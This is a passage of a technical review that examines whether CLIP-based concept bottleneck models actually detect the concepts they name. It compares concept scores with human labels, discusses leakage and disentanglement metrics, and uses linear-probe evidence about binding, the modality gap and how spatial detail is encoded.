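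Turning the scores into yes-or-no labels doesn't avoid the problem. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the label-free method to chest X-rays, using phrases from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP for medical images. It drops any phrase that scores below 0.2 on every training image, then sorts each remaining phrase's scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent". "Loud song" in the table would pass that cut-off. Any set of differing scores can be split into two clusters, so the method would label some of the six birds "loud song" and not others.

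## Concept scores compared with human labels

The filters in CLIP-based models compare one CLIP score with another. Testing whether a score reflects what is in the picture requires images that people have labelled. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) argued in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field had skipped this check. They wrote that concept-based explanations assume a network's features contain the concepts, but that nobody had rigorously validated this assumption, mainly because the field lacked standard measures and benchmarks.

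### The same class with and without the part

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran a simple check of this kind in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each combination of class and concept, such as the kit fox and "tail", they collected photographs of the class that show the part, photographs of the class that don't, and photographs of another class that never has it. They drew random samples from each set, computed the average CLIP score between the sampled images and the concept's name, and repeated the draw ten times.

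The comparison used three datasets. The part labels for ImageNet came from an extension called PartImageNet++. MonumAI contains photographs of monuments, with architectural styles as the classes and elements such as arches, columns and domes as the concepts. For CUB, the concepts were bird parts. The scores in the table are evidently cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Class with the part in view | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
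|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |

The second column of scores is close to the first, even though its photographs, like those in the third, don't show the part named by the concept, such as a tail. On ImageNet, the average falls by 0.17 when the part is missing and by another 4.36 when the class also changes. On MonumAI, the two drops are 0.07 and 1.38. On CUB, photographs without the part score 0.03 higher than those with it, while a change of species lowers the average by 2.88. The presence of the part therefore accounts for at most 5% of the difference between the first and third columns. This suggests that CLIP mostly scores how well the word fits the class.

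The differences are also tiny in absolute terms. The measured rise in score on ImageNet is 0.0017, compared with 0.010 for a curved bill in the earlier example of invented birds.

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the set without the part had the higher average. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and a detector whose scores were unaffected by the part would have a rate of about 50%. The 50% on CUB is therefore no better than chance, and the 40% on the other two datasets is only a little better. Even the 40% probably overstates how reliable CLIP is as a source of concept scores, because averaging over a set of photographs cancels much of the variation from pose, lighting and framing, whereas a CBM has to score one photograph at a time.

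Labeling errors or differences in framing could have hidden a real response to the part. Labeling errors bring the first two averages closer together. If one in five labels were wrong in both sets, the measured gap would be only 60% of the true one. Correcting for that would raise the gap on ImageNet from 0.17 to about 0.28, which is still small compared with 4.36. The effect of framing is harder to dismiss. Photographs with the fox's tail out of the frame are often close-ups, and a large, clear fox may raise the score for any fox-related word. Ruling this out would take pairs of photographs that differ only in the part.

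Kazmierczak and colleagues call the problem concept hallucination, meaning that the model infers an absent concept from its context. Their test uses scores computed from the concept's name, so it shows that these parts can barely be detected from their names. CLIP's features might still encode them.

### Labels from three pretrained models

Debole and colleagues tested more concepts and more sources of labels. They chose three datasets with human or otherwise known labels:

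| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Class to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | computer-generated scenes with one object in a room | 42: ten colours each for floor, wall and object, eight sizes, four shapes | whether the object is a red pill |
| CelebA | photographs of celebrities | 39, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick" | gender |
| CUB | photographs of birds | 112 attributes | one of 200 species |

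Every model in the study used the names of these concepts as its list. Phrases about birdsong or the hardness of diamond therefore can't explain a poor result, as they might with a list from GPT-3. (A few of the CelebA concepts are matters of opinion, such as "attractive" and "big nose", and no detector can agree with such labels more closely than people agree with each other.)

Debole and colleagues compared the labels with the answers of three pretrained models, CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA. Grounding DINO is an object detector that draws a box around whatever a text names, and LLaVA answers questions about images. Both give yes-or-no answers, but CLIP gives a number, so they used some labelled test images to fit a cut-off for each concept. The fitted cut-offs gave CLIP an advantage that a model without concept labels would not have. On Shapes3d, they counted only the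 highest-scoring option in each group, such as the ten floor colours, as CLIP's answer.

In the next table, precision is the share of "present" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model found. Both are averages over concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
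| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Each Shapes3d scene contains exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random answers would have a precision of about 0.12. CLIP did better, but about two in three of its answers were wrong, and LLaVA was hardly better than guessing. Most of these concepts are easy for people to label, because they are plain colours, sizes and shapes in uncluttered pictures.

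Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on, since the models must have seen colours and shapes before. Another possible cause is that CLIP detects a colour without linking it to the right object. In a label-free CBM trained on CLIP's scores, they found that the score for "green object" also carried information about lime objects and about green and lime floors and walls.

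### Right classes from wrong concepts

They then trained CBMs on these labels and scores. LaBo and the label-free CBM use CLIP. VLG-CBM (vision-language-guided CBM) learns from Grounding DINO's yes-or-no labels, and a baseline learns from LLaVA's answers. For comparison, they trained a standard CBM on the human labels.

The metric for class predictions is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The metric for concepts is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The figures are averages over five training runs.

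| Model | Shapes3d: class F1 | Shapes3d: concept AUC | CelebA: class F1 | CelebA: concept AUC | CUB: class F1 | CUB: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
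| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free CBM recognises the red pill with an F1 of 0.96, although its concept AUC is only 0.31. On CelebA it predicts gender better than the CBM trained with human labels, again with much worse concept scores. On CUB the two models predict species almost equally well, but their concept scores differ widely. Users therefore can't tell from the class predictions that most of the concepts these models give as reasons are unreliable.

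A linear layer can get the class right from wrong concepts because it can combine their errors. Imagine that the score for "red object" responds equally to a red object and a red floor, and that the score for "red floor" responds fully to a red floor and half as strongly to a red object. With F for a red floor and O for a red object, each either 0 or 1, the two scores are

"red object" = F + O

"red floor" = F + 0.5·O

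Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.5·O, which depends only on the object. The final layer can learn this subtraction from class labels by giving "red object" a positive weight and "red floor" a negative one. Its prediction is then correct, but a user would read in the explanation that a red floor counts against a red pill, even though the floor is irrelevant.

The results also show that the label-free CBM closely copies CLIP. Debole and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.30 on Shapes3d, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB for CLIP's raw scores, and 0.31, 0.41 and 0.25 for the CBM's concept layer. On CUB, the concept layer used features from a network trained on birds, but its scores were no closer to the human labels than CLIP's.

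Many of the AUC values are oddly below 0.5. A score with an AUC of 0.25 ranks the image without the concept higher three times out of four, so reversing its sign would give a decent detector with an AUC of 0.75. It is hard to see why CLIP would be reliably backwards on three unrelated datasets, and the 50% failure rate that Kazmierczak and colleagues found on CUB doesn't suggest such a reversal. Debole and colleagues define the measure as the ordinary AUC and mention no rescaling, but the values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where a useless score gets the concept's frequency instead of 0.5. That frequency averages 0.12 on Shapes3d, so a value of 0.31 would mean a weak detector that is still better than chance. This is a guess from the numbers and needs checking. Under either measure, a higher value means closer agreement with the labels, so the order of the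 models stands.

CLIP's results on CUB also look better in precision and recall (0.53 and 0.58) than in AUC (0.25). Debole and colleagues attribute this to the cut-offs they fitted on labelled images.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the CLIP-based models, which normally use far more than 112 concepts. Debole and colleagues think the longer lists partly explain why the published accuracies on CUB are higher. They think LaBo's F1 is only 0.27 mainly because it is the only model without a network trained on CUB. They also switched off the last two filters of the label-free CBM so that it would keep the whole list. Those filters might have removed some of the worst concepts, though not reliably.

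### Leakage, entanglement and impurity

AUC measures only whether a concept's score tends to be higher when the concept is present. Debole and colleagues used three more measures to examine what else the score responds to.

The first is for leakage. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one simple classifier on the human labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's. Then

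LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / (k · Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers with human labels, so that the highest possible value is 1. Take three concepts for which the human labels give an F1 of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05, the positive ones add up to 0.5, and k · Z equals 1, so LEAK is 0.5. The idea is that the colour of the floor should be of no help in finding a red pill, and a "floor colour" score that does help must contain something else.

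The measure worked as intended on synthetic data. It gave 0.02 for random scores, 0.001 for noisy copies of the true concepts, and between 0.58 and 0.96 for scores with the class deliberately mixed in.

Disentanglement (DIS) asks whether each score is informative about one concept only. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, learns to predict every human label from all the model's scores, and the researchers record how much each score contributes to each prediction. If P(i,j) is the share of score i's contributions that go to concept j, then

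D(i) = 1 + Σⱼ P(i,j) · log P(i,j)

with logarithms to base k. A score that helps with a single concept gets 1, and one that helps equally with all of them gets 0. With four concepts, a score that serves two of them equally gets 0.5. DIS is a weighted average of these values.

Some concepts, such as make-up and lipstick, often occur together, and DIS penalises a model for reflecting that. The oracle impurity score (OIS) allows for such relations by comparing the table of contributions with a second table, made by having the forest predict the human labels from the human labels themselves. A value of 0 means the two tables match. Higher values mean the scores contain relations between concepts that aren't in the labels, or miss some that are.

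Each cell gives the values for Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB in that order.

| Model | LEAK (lower is better) | DIS (higher is better) | OIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.18, 0.41, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.74, 0.75 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.09 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.14, 0.99, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.39, 0.27 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.81, 0.42, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64, 0.53, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.17, 0.16 |
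| VLG-CBM | 0.06, 0.92, 0.02 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.60 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.10 |

Human labels give the best disentanglement and impurity on all three datasets. On CelebA, the most entangled scores in the CLIP-based models were those for "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling". The CBM with human labels leaks about as much as LaBo on CelebA, so human labels don't prevent leakage. Low leakage isn't always a good sign. VLG-CBM leaks least on Shapes3d because its scores contain so little information that it can hardly detect the red pill.

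The LLaVA baseline's 0.99 on CelebA may be due to its prompt, which includes the class of the image. The 2025 preprint of Debole and colleagues prints the question they put to LLaVA, and it begins with the class. On CelebA the class is gender, which the finished CBM is supposed to predict from the concepts. Including it in the prompt could influence every reply about concepts such as lipstick or necklaces, and the concept layer is then trained on those replies.

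LEAK probably also counts some harmless information as leakage, because the human labels are yes or no while the scores are graded. For example, a score for how bushy a person's eyebrows are would help predict gender more than a yes-or-no label does, while still matching the meaning of "bushy eyebrows".

Across 75 trained models, concept AUC correlated strongly with disentanglement (rank correlation 0.86) and negatively with impurity (−0.76). These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, at least for these two measures. The 75 models come from training each of five models five times on each of three datasets. Because the repeated runs are nearly identical, the evidence is closer to 15 observations than 75, and the paper's tiny p-values exaggerate its strength. The relation between concept AUC and class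 accuracy is not consistent across datasets, since it appears positive on Shapes3d and negative on CelebA.

### When the labels belong to the species

CUB's species-level labels let a model that recognises species pass for a detector of bills and bellies, and it needn't even be very good at recognising them. Suppose that a network names the right species in 80% of photographs and, when it is wrong, picks a similar species that shares 85% of the labels. If it simply read the attributes off the species' row in the table, its concept accuracy would be

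0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97

This is close to what Koh and colleagues reported for their CBMs. The 85% is an invented figure, so the match doesn't prove that those models work this way.

The benchmark row for CUB in the tables above has the same weakness. On that dataset, the concept layer of the CBM with human labels takes as input the 200 outputs of a network that had already learned to name the 200 species, and training then adjusts that network's last layers. It is therefore unclear how much of the AUC of 0.91 comes from recognizing species. The AUC of 0.99 on Shapes3d is better evidence that concepts are detected, because the labels there describe each scene separately. However, that score comes from an ordinary network trained on those labels, so it shows that the concepts are visible and can be learned, but not whether CLIP encodes them.

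Species-level labels also keep the leakage measure from detecting much on CUB. Each species has its own pattern of labels, so a classifier given all the human labels can identify the species perfectly. Concept scores that encode the species can't do better, so the gap between scores and labels stays at or below zero. The label-free CBM can therefore have a leakage of only 0.01 even though its concepts are very poor and its F1 on species is 0.68.

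Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on CUB is also open to doubt, because the same detector reached only 0.18 on Shapes3d and 0.56 on CelebA. According to De Santis and colleagues, the original VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes in advance and looks for each concept only in images of its own classes. This restriction can raise precision even if the annotator ignores the images. Suppose 20 of 200 equally common species have a red belly, and an annotator answers "present" nine times out of ten without looking. If it labels every photograph, its precision is 10% and its recall is 90%. If it labels only photographs of the 20 red-bellied species, its recall is still 90%, but its precision is 100%, because all of those photographs carry the label.

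Grounding DINO's 0.97 and 0.90 look like the second case. Shapes3d and CelebA each have only two classes, so such a restriction could exclude far fewer wrong answers, which fits the lower precision there. Debole and colleagues don't state whether they restricted the questions when they measured the detector, so this explanation is an inference. They attribute VLG-CBM's good concepts on CUB to the quality of Grounding DINO's labels, but if the restriction was in place, much of that quality came from the class labels. LLaVA's precision of 0.92 on CUB is doubtful for a similar reason, since the question named the species and LLaVA may have known what it looks like.

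Without such help, CLIP does poorly on CUB, even though a score that followed the species would do well against these labels. This is compatible with the finding that CLIP scores the class and not the part, because Kazmierczak and colleagues chose pairs of classes in which the concept clearly belongs to only one. A score can separate such a pair by association without reflecting which of 200 species have a grey nape or a buff belly. For fine details of plumage, CLIP's scores appear to match neither what the photograph shows nor what is typical of the species.

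The within-class comparison by Kazmierczak and colleagues avoids the problem with species-level labels, because recognising a class can't help distinguish two images within it.

### A stronger annotator

The models in these tests are small or old by current standards, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger ones might label better. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to label training images for a CBM, and checked it against CUB. They dropped 19 of the 312 attributes because each had fewer than 50 positive examples, then had GPT-4.1 judge 25 randomly selected photographs for each of the other 293, for a total of 7,325 judgments.

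| How GPT-4.1 saw the photographs | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| 25 at once in a grid, with only the attribute's name | 65.9% |
| 25 at once in a grid, plus 25 example photographs of the attribute | 69.5% |
| One at a time, plus the examples | 74.0% |

The examples add 3.6 points, so an attribute's name alone doesn't make it fully clear what counts. However, GPT-4.1 might pick up an accidental feature that the example photographs share. De Santis and colleagues tested for this by replacing 5 of the 25 examples with photographs of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of new photographs that showed that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of other photographs without the right one. The difference could easily be chance, so GPT-4.1 seems to have relied mainly on the attribute's name.

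Whether 74% is a good score depends on how many of the test photographs had the attribute. CUB's groups of attributes have about 11 options each, and a bird usually has only one or a few of them, so a typical attribute is absent from roughly nine photographs in ten. If the sample had that mix, an annotator that always answered "absent" would score about 90%. The sample was probably more even, because GPT-4.1 scored only 69.5% in the grid. It wrongly reported the attribute in about 20% of the photographs without it, so if nine in ten photographs had lacked the attribute, it would have scored at least 72% even if it had missed every attribute that was present. In an evenly divided sample, guessing would score 50%, and 74% would be a modest success.

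Noise in CUB's labels also limits the score, so De Santis and colleagues don't treat the figures as absolute measures of quality. CUB's species-level and per-image labels agree 82% of the time. That figure covers a different set of attributes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4.1's 26% disagreement comes partly from noise in the labels and partly from GPT-4.1's own errors.

Newer models may well do better. For now, the more accurate method is to show photographs one at a time, which takes 25 times as many requests. De Santis and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of labelling for their ImageNet model from $370 to $9,250 and the time from days to months.

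## What trained probes and altered images show about the features

When Kazmierczak and colleagues compared photographs of an animal with and without a visible tail, the CLIP score for "tail" hardly changed. Either CLIP's image features contain almost no information about the tail, or they contain it but the text vector for "tail" points in the wrong direction to detect it. A CBM needs another feature extractor in the first case, but only a better detector on the same features in the second.

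### How a probe tells the two cases apart

To test whether image features encode a concept, a researcher trains a probe on the feature vectors of labelled images. A linear probe computes u·z + a for a feature vector z, using a direction u and a constant a learned in training, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. A CLIP score is also a product u·z, but its u comes from the text encoder and isn't fitted to labelled images. If the trained direction works on new images and the text direction doesn't, the features encode the concept but the text direction fails to detect it. If both fail, either the features lack the concept or the probe was inadequate.

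Here is an invented example with feature vectors of only two numbers. Each pair of numbers is one photograph of a bird.

| Case | Curved bill | Straight bill | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1), (1, 1) | (3, −1), (1, −1) | a straight line |
| 2 | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (3, 0), (−3, 0) | only a curved boundary |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | nothing |

In case 1, suppose the text encoder turns "curved bill" into the vector (1, 0). The two curved bills then get CLIP scores of 0.95 and 0.71, and so do the two straight ones, so the scores don't separate curved from straight. A trained probe would find the direction (0, 1) and classify all four photographs correctly from the second number.

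In case 2, the curved bills lie between the straight ones. Any straight line that leaves both straight bills on one side also leaves everything between them on that side, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four bills correctly. A circle of radius 2 around the origin separates the curved bills from the straight ones, and a small neural network could learn that boundary.

In case 3, the two photographs have the same feature vector. Any detector that works from the features must give both photographs the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

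The limit in case 3 has a general form. Let C be the concept, X the image, Z = f(X) the feature vector and S = h(Z) any score computed from it. Then

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X)

where I(C; Z), the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about C. This is the data processing inequality. The function h can be a probe, a concept layer or a product with a text vector. A text vector brings in knowledge of what a word means, but no knowledge of this particular image. The limit also applies to accuracy. If p(z) is the share of images with feature vector z that show the concept, no detector can be right more often than the average of max(p(z), 1 − p(z)). When 70 out of 100 images with the same vector have a curved bill, the best possible answer is "present" for all of them, and it is right 70% of the time.

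Two photographs almost never have identical vectors when each vector has hundreds of decimal numbers. In practice, a detector can learn a concept from a realistic number of labelled images only if the concept changes the vector enough compared with everything else that varies. This limit applies only to the features that the detector receives, and details missing from a network's final vector may still be present in its earlier layers.

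### Text scores and probes on the same images

The first large test of CLIP on the attributes in CUB was *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022). It computed CLIP scores for the attribute names and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them, without using probes. Replacing the scores with the true attribute labels lowered the classifier's accuracy from 52.6% to 8.0%. If each score had measured what its name describes, accuracy should not have fallen. A classifier trained on the true attribute labels reached 98.0%.

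Some of the fall may be due to scale, since CLIP scores lie in a narrow range and the labels are either 0 or 1. But the weights were also wrong, as only 37.6% of the largest ones were on attributes that the species has, compared with 96.5% for the classifier trained on true labels. The size of the body part didn't explain these errors, because the weights were right more often for nape colour (56.4%) than for the colour of the much larger wings (41.7%).

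Yun and colleagues also used MIT-States, a collection of photographs with labels such as "ripe apple". Each class has only two concepts, an object and its state, and true labels improved the results. The largest weight was on the right object in 68.5% of cases and on the right state in 34.3%. All the scores in the study came from text, so it found that CUB's attributes were hard to detect using text, but did not test whether CLIP's features encode them.

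Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested both kinds of detector on the same images. They studied binding, or connecting an attribute to the right object. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores "a blue square and an orange triangle" as highly as the correct caption. It seems to treat the caption as an unordered bag of words. They used three sets of computer-generated two-object scenes. CLEVR has coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE have animals with different colours or textures.

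For each type of object, such as the cube, a linear probe learned to predict the object's colour or texture from CLIP's image vectors. The combinations of object and attribute in the test set did not occur in training, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

| Dataset | Choosing between the right and the swapped caption by CLIP score (chance 0.50) | Probe on the image vector | Chance level for the probe |
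|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

This is case 1 of the example on a larger scale. A linear probe can recover the answer from the image vector, but the CLIP score does not reflect it.

Comparing the probes with the chance level of 0.12 makes them look slightly better than they are, because a probe could get the cube's colour right about half the time using only information about which two colours are in the scene. Koishigarina and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training image encoders to recognise every attribute in a scene without connecting it to an object. A probe on these encoders' features reached 0.66, far below the 0.96 for CLIP.

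The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 in scenes with two objects to around 0.6 in crowded scenes. In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone was enough. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while scoring the images against captions was no better than guessing.

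These labels describe each scene separately, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a species, as it can on CUB. But the scenes are very simple, and the attributes belong to whole objects, whereas a bird's bill covers a small part of a photograph and its shape varies less clearly than the colour of a cube. The experiment shows that a concept can be well encoded even when its CLIP score is poor, but it is still unknown whether this is true of "curved bill".

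### Why a concept's name can point the wrong way

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. Koishigarina and colleagues cite work that traces this gap to an imbalance of information, since a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions.

A simple model shows how the gap could harm a concept score. Suppose that the text vector for a concept is t = s + g, where s is the direction that would detect the concept and g is an offset that all text vectors have in common. The score for an image with vector z is then

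z·t = z·s + z·g

For a given image, the second term, z·g, is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect CLIP's classification, which compares several phrases on one image. A CBM also needs to compare different images on the same phrase, and z·g can differ between images. Suppose a curved bill gives z·s = 0.02 and a straight one 0.01, while z·g is 0.24 for the first photograph and 0.26 for the second. The straight bill then gets the higher score, 0.27 against 0.26. If the offset g is at right angles to every direction in which images differ, z·g is constant and doesn't affect the comparison.

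In the binding experiments, s itself largely pointed the wrong way, which removing a common offset would not fix. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained probes on the text vectors, to name the cube's colour from the vector of a caption. These probes were almost perfect, so the text vectors also contain the binding. The cosine similarity between the weights of the text probes and those of the image probes was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets. A value of 1 would mean that both encoders represent the information along the same directions.

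They suspect that CLIP's training never required the encoder to learn which colour belongs to which object. A batch rarely contains the same caption with its colours swapped, so the encoder can usually match a photograph to its caption by the objects mentioned. The same reasoning would apply to linking "curved" with a bird's bill.

To test the explanation, they changed the score from z·t to z·(At) and trained only the matrix A, keeping CLIP's encoders frozen and using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. On new images, the accuracy of choosing the right caption rose to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.94. The similarity between the image and text probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Because A changes only the text vectors, the image vectors must already have contained the missing information.

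The improvement was smaller on real photographs. Training on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, raised accuracy on a test of attributes from 0.63 to 0.69. Retraining both of CLIP's encoders reached only 0.71 on the same test. The wrong direction therefore explains nearly all of the failure in the artificial scenes, but perhaps not in photographs. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

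Sometimes the text encoder loses information before any matching, and no matrix applied to its output can recover it. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of the information in a caption's words survives in CLIP's text vector. For one-sentence captions, 98% of the signal survived for colour, but only 52% for spatial relations. Widening the vector from 512 to 768 numbers didn't help. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, had already found that CLIP does badly on the types of prompt its text encoder represents badly.

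*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found a similar ranking using maps of the image regions that contribute to a CLIP score. When the text gave an object's colour, the maps usually marked the right object. They were less accurate for shape and material, and least accurate for size and position. *Concepts from Representations* lists both colour and spatial relations as things an image encoder may fail to capture, but the probe results contradict this for colour, at least in simple scenes.

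### Photographs that CLIP places close together

Other evidence seemed to show that CLIP's image encoder discards visible details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without text. They wrote 300 questions about the visible differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

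The team sorted the differences into nine types and tested ten CLIP-like models on 15 pairs of each type. A model got a pair right only if it matched both images to the right texts, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models matched correctly for the six types closest to CBM concepts.

| Type of difference | OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14, smaller input size) | Range over the ten models |
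|---|---|---|
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 6.7–26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 20.0–66.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 20.0–73.3 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 13.3–46.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 6.7–40.0 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 6.7–33.3 |

Each pair counts for 6.7 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because CLIP places them close together, so the figures don't measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs. Still, none of the ten models did much better than guessing on the presence of specific features, which is the type of difference a CBM most needs to detect.

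Tong and colleagues took high similarity between visibly different images as a sign that CLIP had encoded at least one of them ambiguously. Li, Koh and Du (2024) disagreed in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*. They used What'sUp, a set of real photographs that differ almost only in the position of an object, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. The tail experiment lacked controlled pairs like these. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that uses the same frozen image encoder.

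| What changes | Average cosine similarity of the pair | CLIP: single images, both images | LLaVA-1.5: single images, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (first set) | 0.995 | 49.0%, 1.9% | 99.0%, 98.1% |
| On or under (first set) | 0.971 | 61.7%, 23.3% | 80.1%, 60.2% |
| Left or right (second set) | 0.955 | 54.9%, 10.8% | 100%, 100% |
| In front or behind (second set) | 0.902 | 51.5%, 7.8% | 98.5%, 97.1% |

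In the first row, CLIP is right on about half of the single images but on hardly any complete pairs, because it picks the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 gets nearly all of them right. Vector similarity is a poor guide to difficulty, since CLIP did better on pairs with a similarity of 0.971 than on those with 0.902.

A cosine similarity of 0.995 leaves enough room for a useful difference between two vectors. If both have length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.995) = 0.1 apart, so their CLIP scores could differ by as much as 0.1 for a text whose vector points along the difference between them. That is ten times the gap between curved and straight bills in the earlier invented example. Li and colleagues give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), whose cosine similarity is 0.989 although their entries are in opposite order. A linear detector can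 separate them because the third number minus the first is 2 for one and −2 for the other.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) adds that two images with opposite labels may rightly have a high similarity because they have so much else in common. Two photographs of the same dog and the same table, for example, should have similar vectors, and a classifier needs the direction in which those vectors differ.

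CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. The CLIP score uses the summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors, so LLaVA-1.5's success doesn't show that the summary vector contains the dog's position. Li and colleagues conclude that the patch vectors and their positions preserve the details. A CBM that uses only the summary vector may have no access to those details.

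Another of their experiments suggests that fitting all of an image's details into one vector is part of the problem. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 to turn an image and a question into a single vector, which they compared with text vectors as CLIP does. Accuracy on the first left-or-right set was 97.1% with a question in the prompt and 49.5% without one. The question seems to determine which details reach the vector. CLIP's image encoder receives no question, so the same vector has to be used for every concept on the list.

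The reply is also weaker on the photographs that started the dispute. LLaVA-1.5 answered both questions correctly for 25.3% of the pairs Tong and colleagues collected, about the same as guessing, compared with 14.0% for CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 did better when Li and colleagues showed it both images at once, so the encoder retains at least some of the differences. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that making CLIP's vectors more like DINOv2's raised the average for one version of CLIP only from 12.6% to 15.6%, which is 4 more pairs out of 135.

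### The answer depends on where the probe looks

Probes on other encoders confirm that position is easier to find in some parts of a network than in others. *Sophon* (2026) trained linear probes on successive layers of DINOv2 and of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP with a different training loss. Probes on both models identified the direction between objects with about 85% accuracy, roughly matching the best result for CLIP. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so an encoder can learn about direction without text. But in both networks the information about direction was concentrated in the middle layers, and a CBM usually takes its features from the end of the network.

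*SpaRRTa* (2026) compared DINOv2 with VGGT, a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. DINOv2 was better at recognising spatial relations with a linear probe on the summary vector, but VGGT was better with a probe that combined all the patch vectors. Attention maps suggested that VGGT spreads information about the positions of objects across its patch vectors, which a probe on the summary vector can't read.

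A claim that a network "encodes" a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the vector and the type of probe. For a CBM, the relevant probe receives the same vector as the concept layer and is no more flexible than that layer. The poor counting result for CLIP came from a linear probe on a single vector per image, so it is direct evidence that "five objects" is a poor concept for most CBMs. The patch vectors might allow a more accurate count.

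### Probes that succeed through a correlate

A successful probe can mislead too, because it can learn any cue that predicts the label. In PUG:SPAR, the animals on the left are always blue or covered in grass, and those on the right are red or covered in stone. A probe could reduce four options to two by checking which side the animal is on. To rule this out, Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE, where position and attribute are independent. Accuracy on it was still 0.95, so position can't have been the main reason for the probe's success.

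Researchers cannot rearrange real birds in this way, but they can trace which parts of a photograph a model uses, or alter the photograph. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tries the first approach with heat maps, but a heat map is an estimate, and different ways of computing one can give different results. Covering part of the photograph and computing the score again is more direct.

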